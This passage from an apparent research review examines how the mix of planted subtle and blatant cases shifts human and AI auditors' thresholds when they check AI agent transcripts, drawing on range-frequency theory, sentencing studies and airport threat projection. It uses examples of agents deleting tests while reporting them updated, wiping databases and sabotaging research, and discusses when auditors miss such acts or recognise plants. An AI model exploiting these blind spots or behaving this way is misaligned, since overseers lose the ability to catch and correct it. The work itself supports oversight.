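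In a long queue, it would take many more planted cases to change the ranking than to change the range. One extreme case stretches the range of 1,000 transcripts as much as the range of ten, but it hardly alters the ranking of the 1,000. If the extreme case in the middle row had a suspiciousness of 20, the deleted test would have a J of 0.49 and the auditor would pass it. An organisation that plants only a few cases should therefore pay attention to how extreme the worst one is. This assumes that auditors keep the extreme case in mind, which they may not do for long.

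The average can't account for all of this. A queue with the values 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 10 and another with 0, 0, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6 both have an average of 4, so Helson's theory in its simplest form predicts that the deleted test will look the same in each. Under range-frequency theory, its J is 0.53 in the first queue, where it outranks most of the other cases, and 0.44 in the second, where it ranks near the bottom.

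### Exam scores and numerals

Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, tested the theory on a task that resembles auditing in one respect, in that most participants had to combine two pieces of evidence. They asked 160 undergraduates to rate hypothetical students' performance on a nine-point scale from "very very bad" to "very very good". Most saw two exam scores for each student. Some rated a class in which most students had low totals, and others a class in which most had high totals. Both classes covered the same range of scores and included the same 40 students, with 120 others added to skew the totals low or high.

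The 40 students who appeared in both classes received higher ratings in the weak class, which a comparison with the class average could explain. Mellers and Birnbaum also found that these students' ratings in one class formed a curve when plotted against their ratings in the other. Adaptation-level theory doesn't account for the curve, because it implies that a change of context shifts or stretches all the ratings in the same way, which should produce a straight line.

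They also rescaled the ratings so that the weakest shared student scored 0 and the strongest scored 1 in both classes. If context had only shifted or stretched the ratings, the students in between would have had the same scores in both classes. Instead, all 38 students' scores lay above a straight line between the two extremes in the weak class and below it in the strong class. Range-frequency theory predicts this, because a middling student outranks most of a weak class but few of a strong one.

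Birnbaum had reached a similar conclusion in 1974 with numerals. People rated the size of numbers from nine different distributions. The distribution strongly affected their ratings, in a way that fitted range-frequency theory but not generalised versions of Helson's theory. Printed numbers are equally easy to read in any list, so the effect does not depend on faint or confusing evidence. An auditor who understands exactly what the agent did to the test could still rate the act differently in a different queue.

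In the exam study, context also changed how much a second piece of evidence affected the rating. In the weak class, a better score on one exam raised the rating less if the other score was already high, while in the strong class it raised the rating more. Most participants followed the pattern for their class (39 of 52 in the weak class and 37 of 54 in the strong one).

The ranking explains why. In the weak class, most students are crowded near the bottom, so a few extra marks move a poor student past many others but a good student past only a few. A working audit queue resembles the weak class, because most transcripts are barely suspicious. If the result carries over, a mismatch between the agent's summary and its files should add a lot to the suspicion rating of an otherwise clean transcript. If the organisation fills the queue with blatant planted cases, most cases will be near the top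 of the scale, and the same mismatch should add less.

### Whether context changes the impression or only the answer

The mix could change how suspicious a transcript seems to the auditor, or it could change only how the auditor turns the same impression into a rating. Mellers and Birnbaum's results favour the second possibility. When they worked backwards from the ratings to the value people placed on each exam score, they got nearly identical values for the two classes. The class seemed to matter only when people turned their overall impression of a student into a number.

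If the mix affects only the last step, it should not change which of two transcripts an auditor finds more suspicious. An organisation that can investigate ten transcripts a week could choose the ones each auditor scored highest without worrying much about the mix. But it could not compare scores from months with different planted cases.

Some evidence from colours suggests that the impression can change too. Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, replicated the finding of Levari and colleagues that people extend the category "blue" when blue becomes rare. In a further task, people judged how similar colours were without naming a category. The two categories were equally common in one condition, while 90% of the colours came from one category in the other. Perceived similarity differed between the conditions, which a change in the use of words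 can't explain.

An extension of range-frequency theory to judgments with only two categories proposes that people compare each item with a typical member of each category, on a scale that already reflects range and ranking. Context should then affect how well people can tell two items apart, as well as where they put the boundary. In an experiment where people sorted squares into two size categories, they did distinguish the same squares better when the range was narrower or when more of the other squares were close to those squares in size.

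The basic formula roughly illustrates how this could work in an audit. In the queue with no blatant cases, a transcript with a suspiciousness of 3 has a J of 0.56, which is 0.17 below that of the deleted test. In the queue with five blatant cases, the gap is 0.11. If auditors' judgments are equally erratic in both queues, they would be about 1.6 times as sensitive to the difference in the queue without blatant cases.

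A mix with many subtle cases might therefore raise d' on borderline cases as well as lower the threshold. This complicates the test with probe cases. If d' on the probes changes after the mix changes, the change in the auditors' skill may be temporary and may reverse when the old mix is restored.

### Yes/no flags and graded scores

In 1986, Parducci and his colleague Douglas Wedell reported that skewed distributions affect ratings most when people have only two categories to choose from, and less when the scale is longer. A skewed distribution acts through the ranking, so in the formula longer scales have a higher w. The queues with one and five blatant cases have the same range, so comparing them shows the effect of w. If w were 0.2, the deleted test would have a J of 0.70 in one queue and 0.44 in the other. If w were 0.8, the values would be 0.48 and 0.41.

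The mix of cases also moves the boundary in other two-category tasks. When people sort sounds into long and short, for example, they set the boundary at a shorter duration if most of the sounds are short. The effect is larger when the longest sound is many times the length of the shortest.

A flag has only two categories, so it is probably the form of answer that depends most on the mix of cases. An organisation could instead ask auditors to score suspicion from 0 to 100 and then apply the cut-off itself. This differs from asking for a confidence rating after a flag, because by then the auditor has already made the two-category judgment.

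Graded scores would reduce the problem but not remove it. Participants in the exam study had nine categories, and the mix still affected their ratings. If a new set of planted cases lowers every score for subtle misbehaviour by ten points, a fixed cut-off of 50 will miss cases it used to catch. The organisation would have to use probe cases to measure the shift and then adjust the cut-off.

Another option is to fix the ends of the scale, for instance by telling auditors that 0 means a session with nothing odd in it and 100 means a wiped database. Range-frequency theory may not reliably predict how this would affect ratings. Masin and Busetto tested four theories of rating, including Helson's and Parducci's, with people who used two end anchors, and found one effect that none of the four could predict. An anchor as extreme as a wiped database might also widen the range and make the deleted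 test look minor, as a blatant planted case might.

### Why ranking alone would flag too many cases

If w were 0, the judgment would depend only on the ranking, and an auditor with a cut-off of 0.5 would flag half of every queue. That prediction is wrong for an audit in which nearly every case is harmless and flags are rare.

Giving some weight to the range helps less than one might expect. Suppose the harmless curve is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as before. The least suspicious transcript in the queue is at −3, and a single planted case is at 5. With w at 0.5, a transcript reaches a J of 0.5 at a suspiciousness of only 0.24, so the auditor would flag about 40% of the harmless transcripts.

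The theory describes how people spread their answers over a scale when nothing tells them how often to use each category. Auditors, however, know that a flag sets off an investigation, and they probably expect misbehaviour to be rare. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting which way a change of mix will push an auditor than how many cases the auditor will flag.

A higher cut-off would make flags rare, but under a pure ranking rule it would act as a quota. An auditor who needed an F of at least 0.95 would flag the top 5% of the queue, whether it contained a lot of misbehaviour or none. Planted cases that ranked in the top 5% would therefore leave fewer flags for real ones.

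The earlier example of 1,000 transcripts shows how much this could matter. It contains 20 real cases, all subtle, with their curve centred at 1. An auditor who flags the top 5% catches about five of them. If the organisation adds 50 blatant cases, centred at 3, the auditor can flag about 52 transcripts, but about 39 of those will be planted cases and only two will be real ones. If the 50 planted cases are subtle instead, the auditor catches about four real ones.

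Few auditors would adopt such a rule deliberately, but a team of investigators that accepts only a fixed number of flags per week imposes something close to it. An organisation with such a limit should raise it by the number of planted cases it expects auditors to flag, so that planted cases do not displace real ones.

### A threshold that follows the cases

Range-frequency theory describes a pattern in people's answers but not how they produce it one case at a time. Treisman and Williams (1984), in *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies*, proposed a mechanism in which the threshold moves a little after each case. They add together three components:

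threshold = reference value + tracking + stabilisation

The reference value is a long-term setting that reflects past experience, instructions, and what people know about prevalence and the consequences of mistakes. Tracking is a brief adjustment that makes people more likely to repeat their latest answer, on the assumption that what was there a moment ago may still be there.

Stabilisation lasts longer and works in the opposite direction. If impressions keep landing above the threshold, it may be too low, so it moves up, and it moves down if they keep landing below. A case whose impression lands far from the threshold moves it more than a borderline case does. Each adjustment fades as further cases arrive.

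When upward and downward steps have equal weight, they cancel out at the average of recent impressions. With the harmless curve centred at 0 and the misbehaviour curve at d', that average is:

k = p × d'

where p is the prevalence. This brings back something like Helson's adaptation level, as the resting point of a process and not as a standard that people consciously apply. It also leads people to answer yes about half the time, whatever the truth. With a d' of 1, the formula gives 49.6% yes answers when the prevalence is 10% and 50.4% when it is 90%.

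In some unfamiliar tasks without feedback, people split their answers about evenly between two options even when the cases are not evenly split. In a 1965 experiment by Parducci and a colleague, people judged whether a light appeared on the left or the right. When it was on the left in 20%, 50% and 80% of trials, they answered "left" 48%, 52% and 53% of the time.

Feedback largely removes the effect in tasks with two answers. Treisman and Williams discuss a 1970 experiment in which people labelled tones as loud or soft. As the true share of loud tones rose from 20% to 80%, the share of "loud" answers rose only from 54% to 56% without feedback, but from 18% to 81% with it. When the same people repeated the task without feedback after 12 sessions with it, their "loud" answers rose from 43% to 69%, so they had kept part of what they learned.

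Treisman and Williams suggest that this happens because reliable feedback strengthens the reference value and suppresses stabilisation. If so, auditors would be most open to drift when they are new, or when they face a kind of misbehaviour for which they have never learned the right answers. The researchers found no such suppression when people had many categories to choose from, perhaps because feedback can't keep so many boundaries fixed at once. This may be a disadvantage of graded suspicion scores, although skewed distributions affect them less.

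The same mechanism can explain why people tend to use every rating equally often. Suppose an auditor grades transcripts from 1 to 4, and far more of them fall into grade 3 than into grade 2 or grade 4. Each transcript in grade 3 pulls both of the grade's boundaries slightly inwards, so some transcripts that would have received a 3 now receive a 2 or a 4.

### Stabilisation when flags are rare

With equal steps, criterion-setting theory leads to flags on about half of all cases, as a pure ranking rule does. Treisman and Williams solve this problem by letting upward and downward steps differ in weight. An impression above the threshold moves it up, and one below moves it down. If the upward steps have 80 times the weight of the downward ones, the threshold settles where about 5% of harmless cases lie above it. Flags can then stay rare even though the threshold keeps adjusting.

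This version makes a worrying prediction about planted cases. Suppose stabilisation alone sets the threshold and the 80-to-1 weighting stays the same. With the subtle curve centred at 1 and the blatant curve at 3, the threshold settles at these points:

| Queue | Threshold, k | Subtle cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless | 1.64 | 26% | 5% |
| 5% subtle misbehaviour | 1.76 | 22% | 4% |
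| 5% blatant misbehaviour | 2.64 | 5% | 0.4% |

The figure for subtle cases in the first and last rows is the share the auditor would catch if such cases appeared. With a few blatant cases in the mix, the auditor catches almost no subtle ones, because each blatant case lands far above the threshold and raises it a lot. Subtle planted cases do much less harm, since many land below the threshold or just above it.

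An auditor who adapts perfectly would instead lower the threshold, as in the earlier calculation. That auditor knows the prevalence of misbehaviour and the make-up of the queue, while stabilisation depends only on the auditor's impressions and raises the threshold after a series of alarming ones. Telling auditors roughly how much misbehaviour to expect, or giving them feedback, should bring them closer to the ideal.

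The table probably exaggerates the danger. In the full theory, the reference value limits these shifts, and an experienced auditor with clear instructions should have a stable one. Treisman and Williams also suppose that people ignore events far outside the normal range. Someone listening for faint clicks might adjust their threshold after an unusually loud click but not after a slammed door. An auditor might likewise treat a wiped database as a different sort of event, irrelevant to judging a deleted test. The experiments behind the theory used lights and tones that took seconds to judge, so nobody knows how long such adjustments would last when each case takes an hour.

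The colour experiments do not settle which theory is better, because Mühlbauer found that both range-frequency theory and criterion-setting theory could predict the size of the shift in "blue" judgments and how it developed over time. A test with transcripts could separate them. In the queue with five blatant cases, an experimenter could replace the two cases at 8 with two at 9.5 and change nothing else. The range would still run from 0 to 10 and the deleted test would still rank fifth, so range-frequency theory predicts that auditors would flag it as often as before. Criterion-setting theory predicts that they would flag it less often, because the average impression is higher. If auditors did flag it less often, an organisation would need to limit how blatant all its planted cases are, not only the worst one.

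## Whether the effects carry over to judging misconduct and AI work

Context affects judgments of wrongdoing as well as judgments of dots and squares. Students and courtroom judges tend to treat an act more leniently after a run of worse ones, although a single very grave case can briefly have the opposite effect. In those studies, people already knew what someone had done and only had to decide how bad it was. An auditor must first find the misbehaviour, and people who check AI agents' work often miss it. No study of these checkers has varied the mix of cases.

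### Misdeeds on mild and grave lists

Parducci tested his theory on moral judgments in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968). According to Leibovitch (2017), in *Punishing on a Curve*, two groups of students each rated how wrong 18 acts were, and six of the acts were the same for both groups. The other 12 were fairly mild for one group, such as cheating at solitaire, and much graver for the other, such as using guns on striking workers. Parducci told the students to follow their own moral values and to rate each act as if it were the only one. Even so, the students who were given the graver acts rated the six shared acts more leniently.

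Range-frequency theory predicts this, because a middling act falls lower in both the range and the ranking when most of the other acts are grave. The experiment can't separate those two influences, and Helson's theory predicts the same result, since the average also changed. But it shows that context can affect moral judgments even when people are told to ignore it. Telling auditors to judge each transcript on its own merits may therefore not be enough.

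The judgments of students in Parducci's experiment shifted in the same direction as those of people who rejected more ambiguous research proposals when clearly unethical ones became rare. Social judgments don't always shift this way. In their review *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) note that people's standards for body size shifted with prevalence when they judged women but not men. They suggest that the effect may depend on what people have already learned about a category. If so, it could be strong for some kinds of AI misbehaviour and absent for others.

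In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) had 81 undergraduates rate 16 of Parducci's acts on a scale from 1 ("not particularly bad or wrong") to 9 ("extremely evil"). Poisoning a neighbour's barking dog averaged about 8, and keeping a dime found in a telephone booth averaged about 1.2. The students disagreed far more about acts in the middle. Ratings of the dime had a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with 2.3 for giving money to a cause one doesn't believe in to escape criticism. An AI deleting a test probably also falls in the middle, so auditors may disagree about it even before anyone changes the mix of test cases.

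Birnbaum then asked other students to rate pairs of acts together. They rated most pairs as worse than the average of the two acts, especially when one act was much graver than the other. A grave act therefore makes a lesser act on the same list seem milder, but it dominates the judgment when the two are rated together. If auditors respond similarly, a wiped database in one transcript could make a deleted test in another look minor, while a transcript containing both would look nearly as bad as the wiped database alone.

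### Judges with mild and grave caseloads

Criminal sentencing is a more demanding test, because the decisions have serious consequences and professionals make them. The laboratory results that Leibovitch reviews mostly agree with Parducci's. In 2016, for example, Rodríguez and Blanco gave students five criminal cases in sequence. The first four were either all mild offences or all serious ones, and the last was always the same robbery. Students who had read about serious offences chose the lightest sentences for the robbery more often.

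Real courts are harder to study because judges who handle grave crimes and give short sentences for robbery might have been lenient to begin with, or their court might have different customs. In *Relative judgments* (2016), Leibovitch avoided this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges in Pennsylvania. Random assignment gives judges in the same court similar caseloads over a long period, but in the first few months some judges happen to draw graver cases than others.

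Pennsylvania law gives every offence a gravity score from 1 to 14, so Leibovitch could track the gravity of the cases each judge had handled. Leibovitch paired newly elected judges who had started hearing criminal cases in the same district and the same year, but one of whom had begun with graver cases than the other. The judges who began with graver cases were similar to the others in sex, political affiliation and earlier experience as prosecutors or defence lawyers. The differences in case gravity evened out after about three months, on average, and Leibovitch compared only the sentences the judges gave after that.

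Judges who had begun with milder cases gave sentences that were two months longer on average, which is 25% of the sample's eight-month average. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to exceed the state's sentencing guidelines or use the guidelines' harsher range for aggravated cases. The difference between the groups disappeared after about six months.

Leibovitch suggests that judges rank each case against the others they have handled. The result can't confirm this explanation, because a graver caseload also has a higher average and may have a different range. New judges may still be learning what sentence is normal, which would make them easier to influence than experienced ones, and new auditors are in a similar position. If the result carries over, an auditor who trained mainly on blatant cases could remain too lenient towards subtle ones for months after moving to an ordinary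 queue. The labellers in the study by Epping and colleagues likewise applied what they had learned from one set of images to another.

Leibovitch proposes showing judges how other courts have sentenced the same offence, so that they don't rely only on their own caseload for comparison. An organisation could similarly give auditors a fixed set of past cases, each with verdicts from several reviewers. This would give auditors with different queues a common standard, though nobody appears to have tried it with AI transcripts.

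Sentencing involves choosing a number, whereas an auditor chooses between two options. Leibovitch mentions a 1934 medical study that is closer to auditing. Doctors examined 389 children and decided which of them needed their tonsils removed. The researchers sent the children whom one doctor had cleared to another doctor, who recommended surgery for about half of them, and the same thing happened with the next doctor. The doctors may have judged each child against the rest of the group, or they may have expected half of any group to need surgery. If a second auditor rereads only the transcripts that the first has passed, either habit could lead the second to flag many harmless ones because the most suspicious ones are gone.

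### The days after a murder case

A grave case can also make later cases seem worse. A judge who has just imposed a very long sentence might use it as a starting point for the next defendant and not adjust far enough down. This effect, called anchoring, would lengthen sentences after a grave case, whereas contrast would shorten them. Laboratory studies of sentencing have found both effects.

Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, looked for these effects in 117,915 felony sentencing decisions by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, between 2011 and 2022. Each time a judge sentenced someone for first-degree murder, Srinivasan compared that judge's other sentences, before and after, with those of judges in the same courthouse who had not sentenced a murderer during that period. The comparison controlled for the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's race, sex and age.

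In the ten days after a murder sentence, judges sentenced other defendants to 97 days more than expected, which is 13% of the average sentence. Over the following 90 days, sentences were still 37 days longer. The initial rise was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer than for others, which suggests that judges were harshest towards people who reminded them of the murderer.

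Srinivasan describes the effect as similar to anchoring but doesn't claim that the length of the murder sentence caused it. A murder case might also leave a judge angry or frightened, or convinced that violent crime is more common. Judges may also have postponed some of their worst cases until the murder case was over. The share of serious charges did rise slightly in those ten days. The analysis adjusted for the type of charge but couldn't adjust for differences between cases that the data did not record.

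The Cook County and Pennsylvania studies concern different situations, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. In Pennsylvania, Leibovitch studied new judges after months of generally graver or milder cases. In Cook County, Srinivasan studied the effect of one grave case on mostly experienced judges who regularly sentenced murderers. Murder was already within these judges' range, and one more case would hardly have changed how the others ranked. Range-frequency theory therefore predicts little change in Cook County, so some other process must explain the rise. A single case might have a strong effect that fades within weeks, while the overall mix of cases slowly changes what seems normal.

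If both effects occur in auditing, seeing a transcript in which an AI wiped a database could make an auditor more likely to flag the next few transcripts, while seeing such cases regularly could make the same auditor more lenient over time. Probe cases placed right after blatant ones would then misrepresent the long-term effect. The similarity between cases could also matter, since a wiped database might make an auditor more suspicious of other database work than of test maintenance.

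Anchoring on a previous sentence may matter less for a yes/no flag, which has no number to copy, than for a suspicion score from 0 to 100. For yes/no decisions, Srinivasan points to a 2016 study of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires by Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue. They found signs of the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect one outcome to be followed by the other. An auditor who made this mistake would be less likely to flag a transcript right after flagging another. Contrast would produce the same pattern, so the order of an auditor's flags would not show which of the two caused it.

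### Reluctance to play down a lesser wrong

People may also condemn a lesser wrong strongly because they don't want to appear to excuse it. Geiser, Silver and Small (2025), in *Reluctance to Downplay*, ran seven experiments with 6,075 adults in the United States. When participants judged a lesser wrong and then a worse one, they readily condemned the worse one more. When they judged the worse one first, they distinguished less between the two, and often condemned them equally even though one was plainly worse. An earlier poster on the same idea, *Reluctance to Downplay Harm* (Geiser, 2022), gives the example of harming two people and harming three.

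The researchers argue that people worry about how a milder judgment will look, because calling one wrong less bad than another can sound like making light of it, which reflects badly on the speaker. The difference between the two directions was larger for wrongs that seemed especially important to condemn, which supports this explanation. Observers' judgments of other people's moral character followed a similar pattern, so people may have good social reasons to avoid milder condemnation.

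An auditor who had just flagged a wiped database might therefore flag a deleted test as well, to avoid seeming to condone it. Parducci's experiment would suggest the opposite. The difference may be that Parducci's students rated long lists of unrelated acts, where a lenient rating of one would not have looked like a comment on another. The smaller distinction also doesn't prove that people condemned the lesser wrong more than they would have on its own. They might instead have condemned the worse one less when it came first.

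It is unclear how much of this applies to AI systems. Auditors may feel less social pressure to condemn software than to condemn a person, particularly if only an investigator sees their verdicts. The pressure could be greater if colleagues can see each auditor's verdicts. An organisation could test this by comparing what auditors flag when their verdicts are private with what they flag when colleagues can see them.

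### Noticing a fault and thinking it serious

Parducci's students read a plain description of each act, and the judges in Pennsylvania and Cook County sentenced people whose guilt was already settled. These studies therefore measured only how serious a wrong seemed. To flag a deleted test, an auditor has to notice the deletion and then decide that it matters.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of each kind of failure. Participants used a web-browsing agent for small tasks such as ordering a pizza. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the order and believed it, although the agent had added only two. Another noticed an error in a task but considered the result acceptable. Both would be recorded as misses in a simple count.

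Suppose an auditor notices a deleted test in 60% of the transcripts that contain one, and flags 80% of those. The hit rate is 48% (0.6 × 0.8). If a mix of blatant cases makes deleted tests seem minor, and the auditor flags only 60% of the ones they notice, the hit rate falls to 36%. It also falls to 36% if the auditor's opinion of deleted tests stays the same but they notice only 45% of them.

The false-alarm rate helps to distinguish these explanations, but an organisation could test them more directly by removing the need to search. After changing the mix, it could give auditors a short description of the act, such as "the agent deleted a test and reported that it had updated it", and ask whether they would flag it. If their answers shift, the mix has changed how serious the act seems. If their answers stay the same but they miss more deleted tests in full transcripts, they are probably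 failing to find or understand the evidence. The sentencing research supports a prediction only about how auditors judge the descriptions.

### People who oversee AI agents

Recent experiments with AI agents have focused on whether people find faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment that revealed the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

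Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. People who frequently used AI agents did no better than those who didn't.

Participants were also confident in most of the solutions where they had missed the silent defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such tasks. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work differed more between the two outcomes, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. They also spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes versus 5.8).

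Confidence ratings are a limited measure of auditors' thresholds. If auditors pass most subtle cases with high confidence, nearly all of those cases will get the same rating, so the ratings will not show which ones the auditors came close to flagging. Asking auditors how thoroughly they checked each transcript, and logging the time they spent on it, would provide some of the missing information.

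Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Overall, participants caught 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% after. But they caught 12 out of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, and only 1 out of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for task difficulty, although those 11 tasks came from just six people. If the pattern is real, a blatant fault makes people more alert for a very short time, much as a murder case briefly affected the judges in Cook County. An organisation could not rely on an occasional blatant case to keep auditors alert to subtle ones.

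Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment. They then learned how their first three solutions had fared, and caught 51% in the second half. Practice might explain the improvement, or the feedback might have made participants more willing to suspect the agent. The researchers measured success by whether participants fixed a planted defect, which gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, so the results can't show whether their threshold for suspecting it fell.

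Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence. They ran three studies of 12 people each, using the same web-browsing agent. In the first, people working with the agent got the wrong result in 5 of 10 attempts at one task and 10 of 12 attempts at another. They then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work, and used what they learned to build a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

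People found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who used the original display. This increase was large, at 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for accuracy. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Many people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent had followed a reasonable process, which is a poor guide to whether it carried out each step correctly.

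The auditors studied by Shenoy and colleagues also could barely tell sabotaged AI research from honest work. They gave a sabotaged record a higher suspicion rating than an honest one 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

None of this research shows how the mix of cases affects auditors, because no experiment gave different groups different proportions of subtle and blatant faults. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, everyone completed two tasks of each kind, and two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect. A modified version could test the effect of the mix by showing one group mostly visible failures and another mostly silent defects, then having both review the same borderline cases and harmless look-alikes. Participants would also need to record a verdict on every case, including those without defects, so that researchers could calculate a false-alarm rate.

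### AI reviewers

Organisations also use AI systems to review the work of other AI systems, and these reviewers' thresholds can shift too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 19 tasks in which an AI assistant had recommended a restaurant. Each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke exactly one. The reviewing model could always see the customer comment that revealed any error.

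The researchers had every model judge each recommendation with no account of the assistant's work, with a four-step summary of it, and with longer descriptions in which the assistant claimed to have checked every criterion. When the customer comments did not name the restaurant they described, the models wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations when given no account and 60% when given a longer description. They caught almost every error in both conditions. The signal detection threshold, c, fell from −0.94 to −1.59, so the models needed less evidence to reject a recommendation.

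Naming the restaurant in each comment greatly reduced false alarms, but three models still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. The two Claude models changed little. Sensitivity estimates stayed roughly level, although they are not very informative when hit rates are this close to 100%. The tasks contained no well-hidden errors, so the results don't show whether a detailed account could stop a model from finding one.

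People might react to detailed accounts in the opposite way, because they have limited time to read and a long description of careful checking may persuade them that they needn't repeat it. The participants who trusted the web-browsing agent because its process looked reasonable made this kind of mistake. Chen and colleagues did not test any people, and their five models differed, so the result doesn't hold even for all AI reviewers.

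Their experiment also doesn't test the effect of the mix, because half of the recommendations were correct in every condition. Each model judged each case from a separate prompt, with no record of earlier cases. A model that reviews cases this way can't get used to wiped databases as a person might, unless its prompt or further training exposes it to other cases.

Albrecht and Spektor did change the mix, but they tested a small neural network rather than a language model. The network learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a lower and an upper half. The two halves were about equally common in the first 500 examples, but only 10% of the next 500 came from the upper half. They then tested the network without feedback on a set with few upper-half numbers. It classified almost all of the lower numbers correctly, but only 61% of the upper ones.

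The network became less willing to assign borderline numbers to the rare category, whereas people who judged coloured dots without feedback became more willing to assign borderline dots to it. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence of examples is not enough to produce the human effect. But the network had learned from correct answers, which makes it more like people who receive feedback, and those people also raise their thresholds when targets become rare.

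The network therefore resembles people in some conditions but not in others. Its task also involved only a single number, with no moral judgment or search for evidence. An organisation that uses both AI reviewers and human auditors should measure their thresholds separately, even if both read the same planted cases. A mix that works well for one could make the other miss more misbehaviour or raise too many false alarms.

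## Making planted cases realistic and timing them

An organisation can learn from planted cases how auditors handle real ones only if the auditors treat the two alike. Auditors who can spot the plants may apply a different threshold to them, and the organisation will measure only that threshold. Timing also matters, because people judge a borderline case partly by comparing it with the previous one. Airports have used planted cases for decades, and laboratory studies have tested different ways of scheduling them. Neither the airport work nor the laboratory studies involved AI transcripts, so applying their results to auditors is an extrapolation.

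### Fake weapons in real bags

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied airport software that adds fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. They analysed almost 1.2 million of these projections, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software was set to put a fake threat in 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button and learned at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without the projection. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag or tested it for explosives.

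Screeners have reason to care about their scores, because European Union rules require extra training for anyone whose hit rate falls below a set minimum, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results. The programme may also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted projection, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said projection made the work more engaging.

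About 100 projections per screener were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. To test whether screeners' scores on the projections predict how well they catch real threats, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. A score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of catching the item by nearly 1.5, roughly the difference between catching 79% and 85% of items. Mitroff and colleagues had found in 2017 that the two measures correlated in one dataset but not in another.

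Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than they caught in projections. Projection scores are therefore better for comparing screeners or tracking them over time than for estimating how many real weapons get through. Screeners also rejected many other bags for things like oversized bottles of liquid, so Buser and colleagues had no usable false-alarm rate and couldn't tell whether projection changes anyone's threshold.

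### How real the images look

One possible reason for the lower hit rate in covert tests is that some projections look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% of the images contained a visible flaw, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems.

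The problems were much more common when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than into a bag or suitcase (8%). Images of bags looked more realistic when they had more clutter and more overlapping objects. Viewers often can't tell which object in a crowded X-ray lies on top, so a projected item could plausibly be in more places.

Transcripts may work the same way. A deleted test will probably look more natural in a long session with dozens of file changes than in one where the agent edits two lines. If so, blatant planted cases will tend to be the easiest to recognise as plants, so changing how subtle the planted cases are will also change how many of them auditors recognise.

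Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that projection still serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. They also conclude that hit rates probably overestimate how well screeners detect real threats. However, the raters knew that every image contained a fake threat, and they could press a button to outline it. The study therefore shows how odd the images looked to people examining them for flaws, but not how many a busy screener would recognise as fake.

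One remedy is to project images of whole bags, as the hold-luggage system does, and have someone check each image in advance. Airports can do this only where screeners can't see the actual bag, which rules out most cabin checkpoints. An auditor usually sees only the record, so an organisation can prepare the whole session. If someone edits a finished transcript to show the agent deleting a test, the agent may still run that test later in the transcript. Restarting the agent from the point of the edit would make the later steps consistent with the deletion.

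The closest equivalent to a covert test would be to have an agent misbehave on purpose in a working environment and let the record pass through the usual filters. This would take more effort than editing transcripts, but a few such cases would show whether the edited ones were too easy to spot.

Even a realistic case becomes recognisable if auditors see it or hear about it often enough. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. The screeners might have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, and the data couldn't separate the two explanations. An audit team could separate them by comparing hit rates on new and reused cases that are equally subtle.

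### How recognition distorts the results

Suppose that auditors recognise a share r of the planted cases as plants and flag all of them, and that they catch a share h of the rest. The measured hit rate is then:

r + (1 − r) × h

If auditors recognise 40% of planted cases as plants (r) and flag them all, and catch 50% of the rest (h), the measured rate is 70%. They catch only 50% of real misbehaviour of the same subtlety, because real cases have no signs of being planted. An organisation that knows r can calculate h from the measured rate, but it should do so separately for subtle and blatant cases if auditors recognise one kind as planted more easily.

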